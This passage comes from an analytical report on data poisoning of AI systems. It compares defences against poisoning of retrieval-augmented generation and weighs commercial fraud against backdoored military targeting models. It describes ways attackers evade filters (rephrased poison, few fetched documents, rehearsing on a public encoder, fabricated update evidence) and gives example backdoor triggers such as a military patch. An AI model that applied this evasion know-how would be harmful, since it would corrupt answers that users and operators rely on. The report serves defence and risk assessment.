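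| | RAGSentinel | TRIS | Token influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned texts in the main test | 1 among 10 fetched | 5, with 50 fetched | 5, with 5 fetched |
| Attack success, Natural Questions | 40% → 4% | 67% → 3% | detects 88% of attacks on average across the three collections |
| Attack success, HotpotQA | 60% → 9% | 87% → 14% | |
| Attack success, MS-MARCO | 34% → 5% | 64% → 4% | |
| Correct answers, in the same order | 71% → 69%, 73% → 68%, 82% → 82% | 76% → 74%, 74% → 58%, 82% → 76% | false alarms on 13% of clean questions |
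| Attacker who knows the method | 8% → 11% on HotpotQA | 15% on Natural Questions, with the optional check | not tested |

The table does not show which method is best, because the tests differed. Quan and colleagues' figures are for one small model, Mistral-7B, and their accuracy row compares the system with and without the defence when there is no attack. Munir and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, and their accuracy row compares a clean system with a defended one under attack, which is a harder test.

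Whether RAGSentinel's loss of accuracy is small also depends on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B and no attack under way, correct answers fell from 76 to 61 per cent on HotpotQA and from 86 to 72 per cent on MS-MARCO. An operator would lose about one correct answer in six to guard against an attack that may never come. The defence also weakens as the share of poisoned documents approaches half. PoisonedRAG normally plants five poisoned texts, and when five of ten documents were poisoned, accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 31 per cent.

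Most of TRIS's success against the standard attack comes from its simplest check, which looks for a repeated question. On its own, this check cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 67 to 4 per cent, because the black-box version of PoisonedRAG puts the question into every poisoned text. Munir and colleagues admit that an attacker can easily evade this check by rephrasing the question. Against rephrased poison, the attack success rate was 45 per cent with no defence, 32 per cent with the two fast checks and 15 per cent with the optional one, which added 16 to 19 seconds per question. Attacks also succeeded 85 to 93 per cent of the time when the system fetched only five documents, because TRIS cannot sort so few into reliable groups.

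The tests against informed attackers were fairly weak. Quan and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew every step of RAGSentinel but could not query its encoder. That encoder is a public model, so a real attacker could guess which one it was, download it and practise attacks on it. Munir and colleagues did not test TRIS against an attacker who knew which model it used to group the documents.

Token influence has a different weakness, which is that most of its alarms are false when attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives 100,000 questions and attackers have poisoned the documents for 100 of them. The method would catch about 88 attacks and raise about 13,100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 150 would be real. The false alarm rate is even higher when genuine documents agree with each other, reaching 39 per cent in a small test, because the method cannot distinguish genuine agreement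 from coordinated false claims. Chen and colleagues recommend it as a first screening step, to find cases to examine more closely. The method also misses attacks that use a single document, such as CorruptRAG.

Fake corrections could be a problem for all three methods. RAGSentinel and TRIS favour claims that appear in most documents, so they may discard the first accurate report of a real change. TRIS's optional check makes an exception for documents with evidence of a genuine update, but ToxicRAG fabricates that kind of evidence. The methods' main tests did not include such attacks.

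Tracing is useful after a defence has failed. RAGForensics, for example, starts from a suspicious answer and looks for the passages that caused it, so that the operator can delete them. It helps only after someone has noticed that the answer is wrong.

Researchers have paid much less attention to keeping poisoned documents out of the corpus. Of the 56 defence papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, four mainly concern the corpus, and two of those are about tracing poison afterwards. Only two of the 56 describe defences against attacks on questions that nobody can list in advance, and both defences mainly guard private data. Ordinary controls on a company's document store, such as limits on who can add files and a delay before new ones become searchable, would stop some attacks that the more elaborate filters miss.

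### Military systems

Armed forces can be stricter about data than a company that trains on the open web. In a closed dataset, vetted staff collect, label and sign every picture, which keeps out lapsed domains, altered web pictures and anonymous labellers. A recruited insider can still poison the dataset, and so can an enemy who paints red stars on vehicles, since staff would be signing genuine photographs of a staged scene. Closed records can also be out of date, as they were at Minab, so an army still needs outside sources to check them against.

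A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons. Two cameras that feed the same poisoned model will miss the same vehicles. A radar whose images go to a separate model, trained by another contractor on other data, is a better check. Suppose the poisoned camera model misses 80 per cent of the enemy's marked vehicles and the radar model misses 20 per cent. If the misses are unrelated, only 16 per cent of the vehicles will be missed by both. But this requires the radar to search the whole area, because if operators point it only at objects the camera has detected, it cannot find the vehicles the camera missed.

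Realistic testing has to include details an enemy could change. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but has a backdoor that makes it classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. Random test pictures might never show that patch. A red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, can photograph the same soldier with and without various patches and see whether the model's classification changes. This kind of test would also expose a model that relies on a marking such as a red star, whether or not anyone planted that shortcut.

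The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has a programme called SABER that aims to build a red team for battlefield AI. Reese and colleagues also recommend a dedicated red team or certification body for any AI in a critical role. The number of possible combinations of features limits what testers can do. If an enemy could add or remove ten features, testing each one alone and every pair would take 55 set-ups, but testing every combination would take 1,024. Testers would also miss a trigger that was not on their list, such as a kind of radio interference they had never encountered.

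Since no test can rule out a backdoor, commanders also need a way to work without the system. The small team that runs targeting with Maven could not do the same work by hand. They would have to strike far fewer targets, using maps, older software and skills that fade without practice. A commander could learn from regular exercises without the system how many targets the staff can properly check in a day. These exercises would also weaken one of the attacks Conti proposes, since an army that can work by hand loses less when it begins to distrust its software.

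Restoring an earlier version of the model is quicker than working by hand, if the developers have kept a signed copy. This removes poison that arrived with the latest update, but not poison that both versions learnt from the same data.

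## How the commercial and military cases differ

In April 2024 Jennifer Swanson, the US Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, told a conference that any commercial language model learning from the internet "is poisoned today". She was more worried about "regular" AI, the algorithms that soldiers will use to make decisions in battle, because bad data does more damage there. She also said, "I don't think our data is poisoned now", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief* (2024).

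She uses "poisoning" loosely in her remark about commercial models. Poisoning is deliberate, but much of what a chatbot picks up from the web is ordinary error and prejudice, or propaganda aimed at human readers.

In her remark about the battlefield, she compared the consequences of attacks but not their likelihood, which she had no good way to estimate. Breaking Defense reports that she had asked about a hundred companies how to keep updating battlefield AI safely, and that hardly anyone had an answer. People who call the military threat greater often make the same comparison. More serious errors are a good reason to worry, but a rare attack with terrible results can still do less harm over time than a common one with mild results.

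### Point by point

The table compares a typical commercial fraud with an attack by a peer adversary. Individual cases vary a lot.

| | Commercial fraud | Attack by a peer adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Means and patience | One person or a small network, with weeks or months to make a profit | Intelligence services and hired proxies, with years to wait |
| Aim | Steady income | One failure at a chosen moment |
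| Who can write to the data | Almost anyone with an account or a website | Staff, suppliers and allies, plus anyone the sensors observe |
| Frequency | Constant | Unknown, with no publicly confirmed case |
| When errors show | Often the same day, if the customer notices | After a strike, or never if the system missed a target |
| Time to correct | Minutes to delete a record, months to retrain a large model | Hours to install new software, but days or weeks to develop it |
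| Cost of one error | Usually money | Possibly many lives |

Hershkovitz's memorandum lists eight kinds of attacker, from states down to hobbyists, and describes state campaigns as patient and deniable. A fraudster has to earn back the cost of a fake listing before the map company removes it, while a state can pay for work that may achieve nothing for ten years. But Hershkovitz also stresses that poisoning is cheap. If a few hundred documents are enough, a hobbyist can write them too. A state's extra money then matters mainly for reaching data that outsiders cannot access, for example by recruiting an engineer.

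The attackers' aims affect how much damage they want to do. A fraudster who posts fake locksmith listings on an online map needs people to trust the map, so he has a reason to leave the rest of it alone. An enemy army has no such reason and may be glad if the whole system becomes useless.

The army's attack also has to work at the right time. Suppose every attempt, commercial or military, has an independent one in ten chance of success. A fraudster with 100 listings can expect ten to succeed and is almost certain of at least one. A state that has planted a single backdoor for the first day of a war has a nine in ten chance of failing.

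Fewer people can write to military data than to commercial data, but the number is not small. The US Army's new command platform, NGC2, combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). The Army kept out vendors that could not meet its security requirements. That should make break-ins harder, but a vendor with excellent network security can still train a model on poisoned images.

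A 2022 RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that an army could install a software update within hours, but would need days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and weeks to train its personnel. The study does not estimate how long it takes to notice an attack, because that depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. It covers evasion attacks, and poisoning may well take longer to fix because a developer has to find the bad data and perhaps retrain the model.

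### Expected harm

A simple model combines these differences:

expected harm per year = p × n × h

- p is the chance that an attack succeeds in a given year.
- n is the number of decisions it makes wrong before someone corrects the data or withdraws the system.
- h is the average harm from one wrong decision.

Means, access and frequency mostly affect p. The time needed to notice and correct errors affects n, as does the number of decisions people make with the system each day.

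In the first of two invented cases, a fraud network fills a large city's map with false locksmith listings. At least one such network succeeds every year, so p is 1. The listings divert 40 calls a day for 250 days, so n is 10,000, and each caller overpays by $200. The expected harm is 1 × 10,000 × $200, or $2 million a year.

In the second case, a rival state poisons a target-recognition model so that it takes a certain type of civilian bus for a missile launcher. The army makes five wrong strikes before it withdraws the model, and each strike kills 20 people. To compare deaths with overcharging, the model needs a common unit, so suppose that each death counts as $10 million. Then h is $200 million, and a successful attack costs $1 billion. The expected harm depends on the chance of success:

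| Invented case | p | n | h | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False locksmiths | 1 | 10,000 | $200 | $2 million |
| Poisoned military model, low estimate | 0.01% | 5 | $200 million | $100,000 |
| Poisoned military model, break-even | 0.2% | 5 | $200 million | $2 million |
| Poisoned military model, high estimate | 1% | 5 | $200 million | $10 million |

The comparison depends on the chance of a successful military attack, which is the number people know least about. On the high estimate of that chance, the military attack does five times as much expected harm as the fraud, and on the low estimate it does a twentieth as much. The public evidence doesn't rule out either estimate. Investigators could count the diverted calls and the overcharging, and an army could use exercises to estimate how many wrong strikes it would make before it stopped. If it stopped after one, the expected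 harms would be equal at a 1 per cent annual chance of a successful attack, and if it stopped after ten, at 0.1 per cent.

The result also depends on how many cases are compared. A hundred cities with the same fraud would lose $200 million a year in total, and the military attack would need a 20 per cent chance each year to match that loss. Commercial harm will probably be greater if the comparison is between all commercial poisoning and one army's targeting model, but it may be smaller if the comparison is between a single map and a single model.

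One can also object to putting a price on deaths. At the break-even chance, the military case causes an average of 0.2 deaths a year, while the locksmith case causes none. Anyone who thinks that no amount of overcharging can outweigh a death will rank the military case higher for any p above zero.

An average also doesn't show how unevenly the harm arrives. The city loses about the same amount every year and can plan for it. An army that faces a 0.2 per cent chance of a successful attack each year has about a 90 per cent chance of going 50 years without one, and then it may lose 100 lives in a week. If the failure made the army lose a decisive battle or started a war, h would be far more than $200 million, and a government could reasonably pay more than the average loss to prevent it.

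### Reasons to rank the military threat higher

Rival states have the resources to poison military AI, and at least one has expressed interest in doing so in published work. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a Chinese doctrine of "counter-AI warfare", which targets an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. The doctrine includes feeding poisoned data to an opponent, and a 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists data pollution and backdoors among the methods.

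In an exercise in the Gobi Desert, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of real units, which fooled the other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. The deceived side fired at the decoys, revealing its own positions, and lost more than half of its artillery units. The exercise is good evidence that deception can defeat AI-assisted targeting, but the decoys fooled a finished system whose training data had not been tampered with. The doctrine makes an attempt at poisoning more likely, but it is not evidence that the attempt would succeed.

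A well-funded state has many alternatives to poisoning. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested ways to stop software from identifying a Chinese speaker in a recording. The software was right 82 per cent of the time on untouched clips, and 70 per cent after a sophisticated attack designed with AI methods. Reducing the sampling rate lowered its accuracy to 32 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair because the sophisticated attack was designed to fool transcription software.

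*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) concludes that, for an attacker with network access, ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model. An intruder who can alter a military dataset may also be able to steal plans or shut down the system. Poisoning is still attractive to an intruder who wants the damage to last and to look like an accident.

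Dormant backdoors are a concern because they act when an army is making the most decisions. If a poisoned model had caused errors in 5 per cent (an invented rate) of the first day's 1,000 strikes in Iran, 50 strikes would have been wrong. With n at 50 instead of 5, the break-even chance in the bus example falls from 0.2 to 0.02 per cent a year. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues add that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because developers can easily train a model against a known example. That gives an attacker good reason to save it. But waiting lowers p, since the developer may replace the model before the war begins.

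How soon people notice an error depends more on what the system produces than on who owns it. In *Fighting with Data*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) explains that if a classifier reports a tank, an operator can check the sensor data. If a language model proposes a plan or assesses what the enemy intends, nobody can check the answer in advance. Even the outcome may not show whether the answer was good, because a plan may fail despite being the best one available or succeed despite resting on a false correlation.

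This weakens part of Swanson's ranking, because the recognition algorithms she worried about most are in one respect easier to check than the language models she considered fixable. The exception is a missed target, which leaves the operator no detection to look at. A retailer has a comparable problem with customers who never see its listing, but it can compare sales from month to month. An army at peace may have no equivalent record of the vehicles its software failed to find.

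The harm a military error can do is the least disputed part of the argument. An outdated record led to the Minab school strike, which killed over 170 people according to Klare (2026), *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A false record could have the same result, while a false commercial listing, such as one for a locksmith, is unlikely to kill that many people.

Poisoned civilian systems can also kill people. Hershkovitz describes how a poisoned forecast of electricity demand could leave a grid short of power during a heatwave and cut off hospitals, and how poisoned disease surveillance could hide an outbreak. Like the military examples, these are scenarios. The lethality argument therefore applies to power grids and hospitals as well as armies, and comparing armies only with online maps leaves out the more dangerous commercial uses.

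### Reasons to rank it lower

Closed data is the best reason to think p is small for military systems, because an attacker cannot edit a classified database from the public internet. Swanson proposed protecting language models the same way, by training them on verified military data behind a firewall.

Cross-domain systems, which inspect data as it passes between classified and unclassified networks, provide further protection. Blake writes in *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority* that they can reject data with the wrong format or with values outside an accepted range. He works for a company that sells security products to the military, so he has an interest in recommending them. These checks would stop a position report that puts a ship on a mountain, but they would miss a false report that puts it in a plausible stretch of sea, because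 that report has the right format and an acceptable value.

Armies also want outside data, and Conti considers the American military's reliance on it a weakness. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined the Chinese military's requests for proposals from companies and found that it wanted systems that use open-source data to support strategic decisions. The closed-data argument is therefore strong for a model trained only on an army's own radar images but weak for one that reads foreign news.

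Human checks should reduce n, since an officer who rejects a bad suggestion prevents the harm. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues assume in their scenario that people review the AI's detections of an important target. Such a review can catch a bus that the software has marked as a launcher, but not a launcher that the software has missed.

The Minab school strike shows how reviewers can fail even when they have a detection to check. Reviewers had little reason to doubt the outdated record unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. According to The New Arab, officials reportedly ignored warnings, including alerts in the targeting platform itself, and CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all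 feasible precautions.

The strike shows that an army can have the right information and a warning in its own software and still not stop. A single case cannot show how often reviewers fail, but this one makes it unsafe to assume that n will be close to zero. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that the problem will grow, because people who work with AI come to defer to it and get less practice at judging for themselves. The argument is theoretical and draws on the writings of Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century military theorist. According to Defense One, China's military newspaper has given the country's commanders a similar warning and recommends war games in which officers practise overriding bad advice.

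Additional sensors are another check, but they can fail together. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues discuss a case with no attacker, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had enough sensors, with a camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), but its software combined their data badly. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of the woman at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that could have shown she was about to cross the car's path.

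The lack of a confirmed military case is also evidence, but mainly against a high risk. Suppose that armies had used such systems for ten years and that every successful attack had become public. If the chance of a successful attack were 1 per cent a year, there would be a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. If it were 26 per cent a year, there would be only a 5 per cent chance. Ten years without an attack would therefore be a good reason to reject an annual risk of one in four, but could not distinguish between 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent, the range that decided the invented comparison. The real record is weaker evidence because not every attack would become public.

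Even those who argue for taking the threat seriously offer few real-world examples. Hershkovitz presents four representative cases: Tay, the work on Wikipedia and LAION, the Pravda network and the warfarin study. None involves a military system in service, and two are research experiments.

Commercial services, by contrast, face attacks every day, as Google's yearly totals of fake profiles show. This is the best argument that commercial poisoning does more harm at present, because its p is close to 1 and does not have to be guessed. It is poor evidence about the future of military systems, because a war could suddenly change the attacker's incentives.

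Constant attacks also give commercial defenders practice. Google's staff can study millions of fakes from real attacks and test a new filter on those that arrive the following week. Military defenders must rely on exercises and invented attacks until a war begins. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues compare this to the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, in which each side repeatedly defeated the other's devices and the advantage went to whichever noticed and reacted faster. An army that has never had to correct a poisoned model may be slow to do so the first time, when n is likely to be at its highest.

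### Shared models, shared web pages

Commercial and military systems are becoming less separate, although much of this comparison treats them as distinct. In December 2025 the Pentagon, now called the War Department, opened GenAI.mil, a chatbot platform for its staff. The platform's first model was a government version of Google's Gemini, which uses retrieval-augmented generation and is "web-grounded against Google Search" (War Department, 2025). The department says that this makes the answers reliable and greatly reduces invented ones.

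Letting a model look things up probably reduces how much it makes up, but it also exposes the user to false information published by other people. Google's AI products repeated false claims from Germain's hot-dog page. Similarly, a page with false details about a little-known foreign port could in principle mislead an officer who asks GenAI.mil about it, as it would a shipping clerk. Nobody has publicly reported such a case. GenAI.mil is certified for sensitive but unclassified work, so most mistakes would presumably end up in briefings and paperwork.

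Many people are exposed. By the end of August 2026, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, and the Pentagon was adding versions of ChatGPT and Grok, according to Fortune (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, also signed agreements in May to put their most advanced AI on classified networks.

In 2024, Swanson wanted the military to train language models on its own verified data, and she expected them to help mainly with office work such as summarising documents. But the Maven targeting system now includes a commercial language model, so it combines the "regular" AI she worried about with the web-trained models she called poisoned.

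The commercial and military cases also overlap when states attack civilian services. The Pravda network can reach voters, journalists and soldiers through the same chatbots. It is a state operation that can wait a long time for results, but it uses marketing methods and typically leads a chatbot to give someone a wrong answer. Classifying it as commercial because of its target, or as military because of its sponsor, would greatly change how much harm is attributed to each category.

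Shared models also make separate estimates less reliable. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which people who rely on the same models lose the variety of views that might reveal an error. If a bank, a hospital and an army all use the same poisoned model, one successful attack affects all three, and an estimate of n that covers only the army will be too low. The bank or the hospital might notice the error first, but not if its trigger occurs only in military requests.

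One response is to regulate AI by the stakes of its use instead of by its owner. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, Comiter (2019) proposed mandatory security standards for all government uses of AI and for private uses in which an attack could have severe consequences for society. Standards for lower-risk private uses would be voluntary. This would put a hospital's dosing model under the same kind of rules as a targeting system, but ownership would still matter in low-risk cases. An army clerk's chatbot that only drafted leave forms would have to meet the standards, while a shopper's chatbot could be exempt, even if both ran on the same model and retrieved the same false page.
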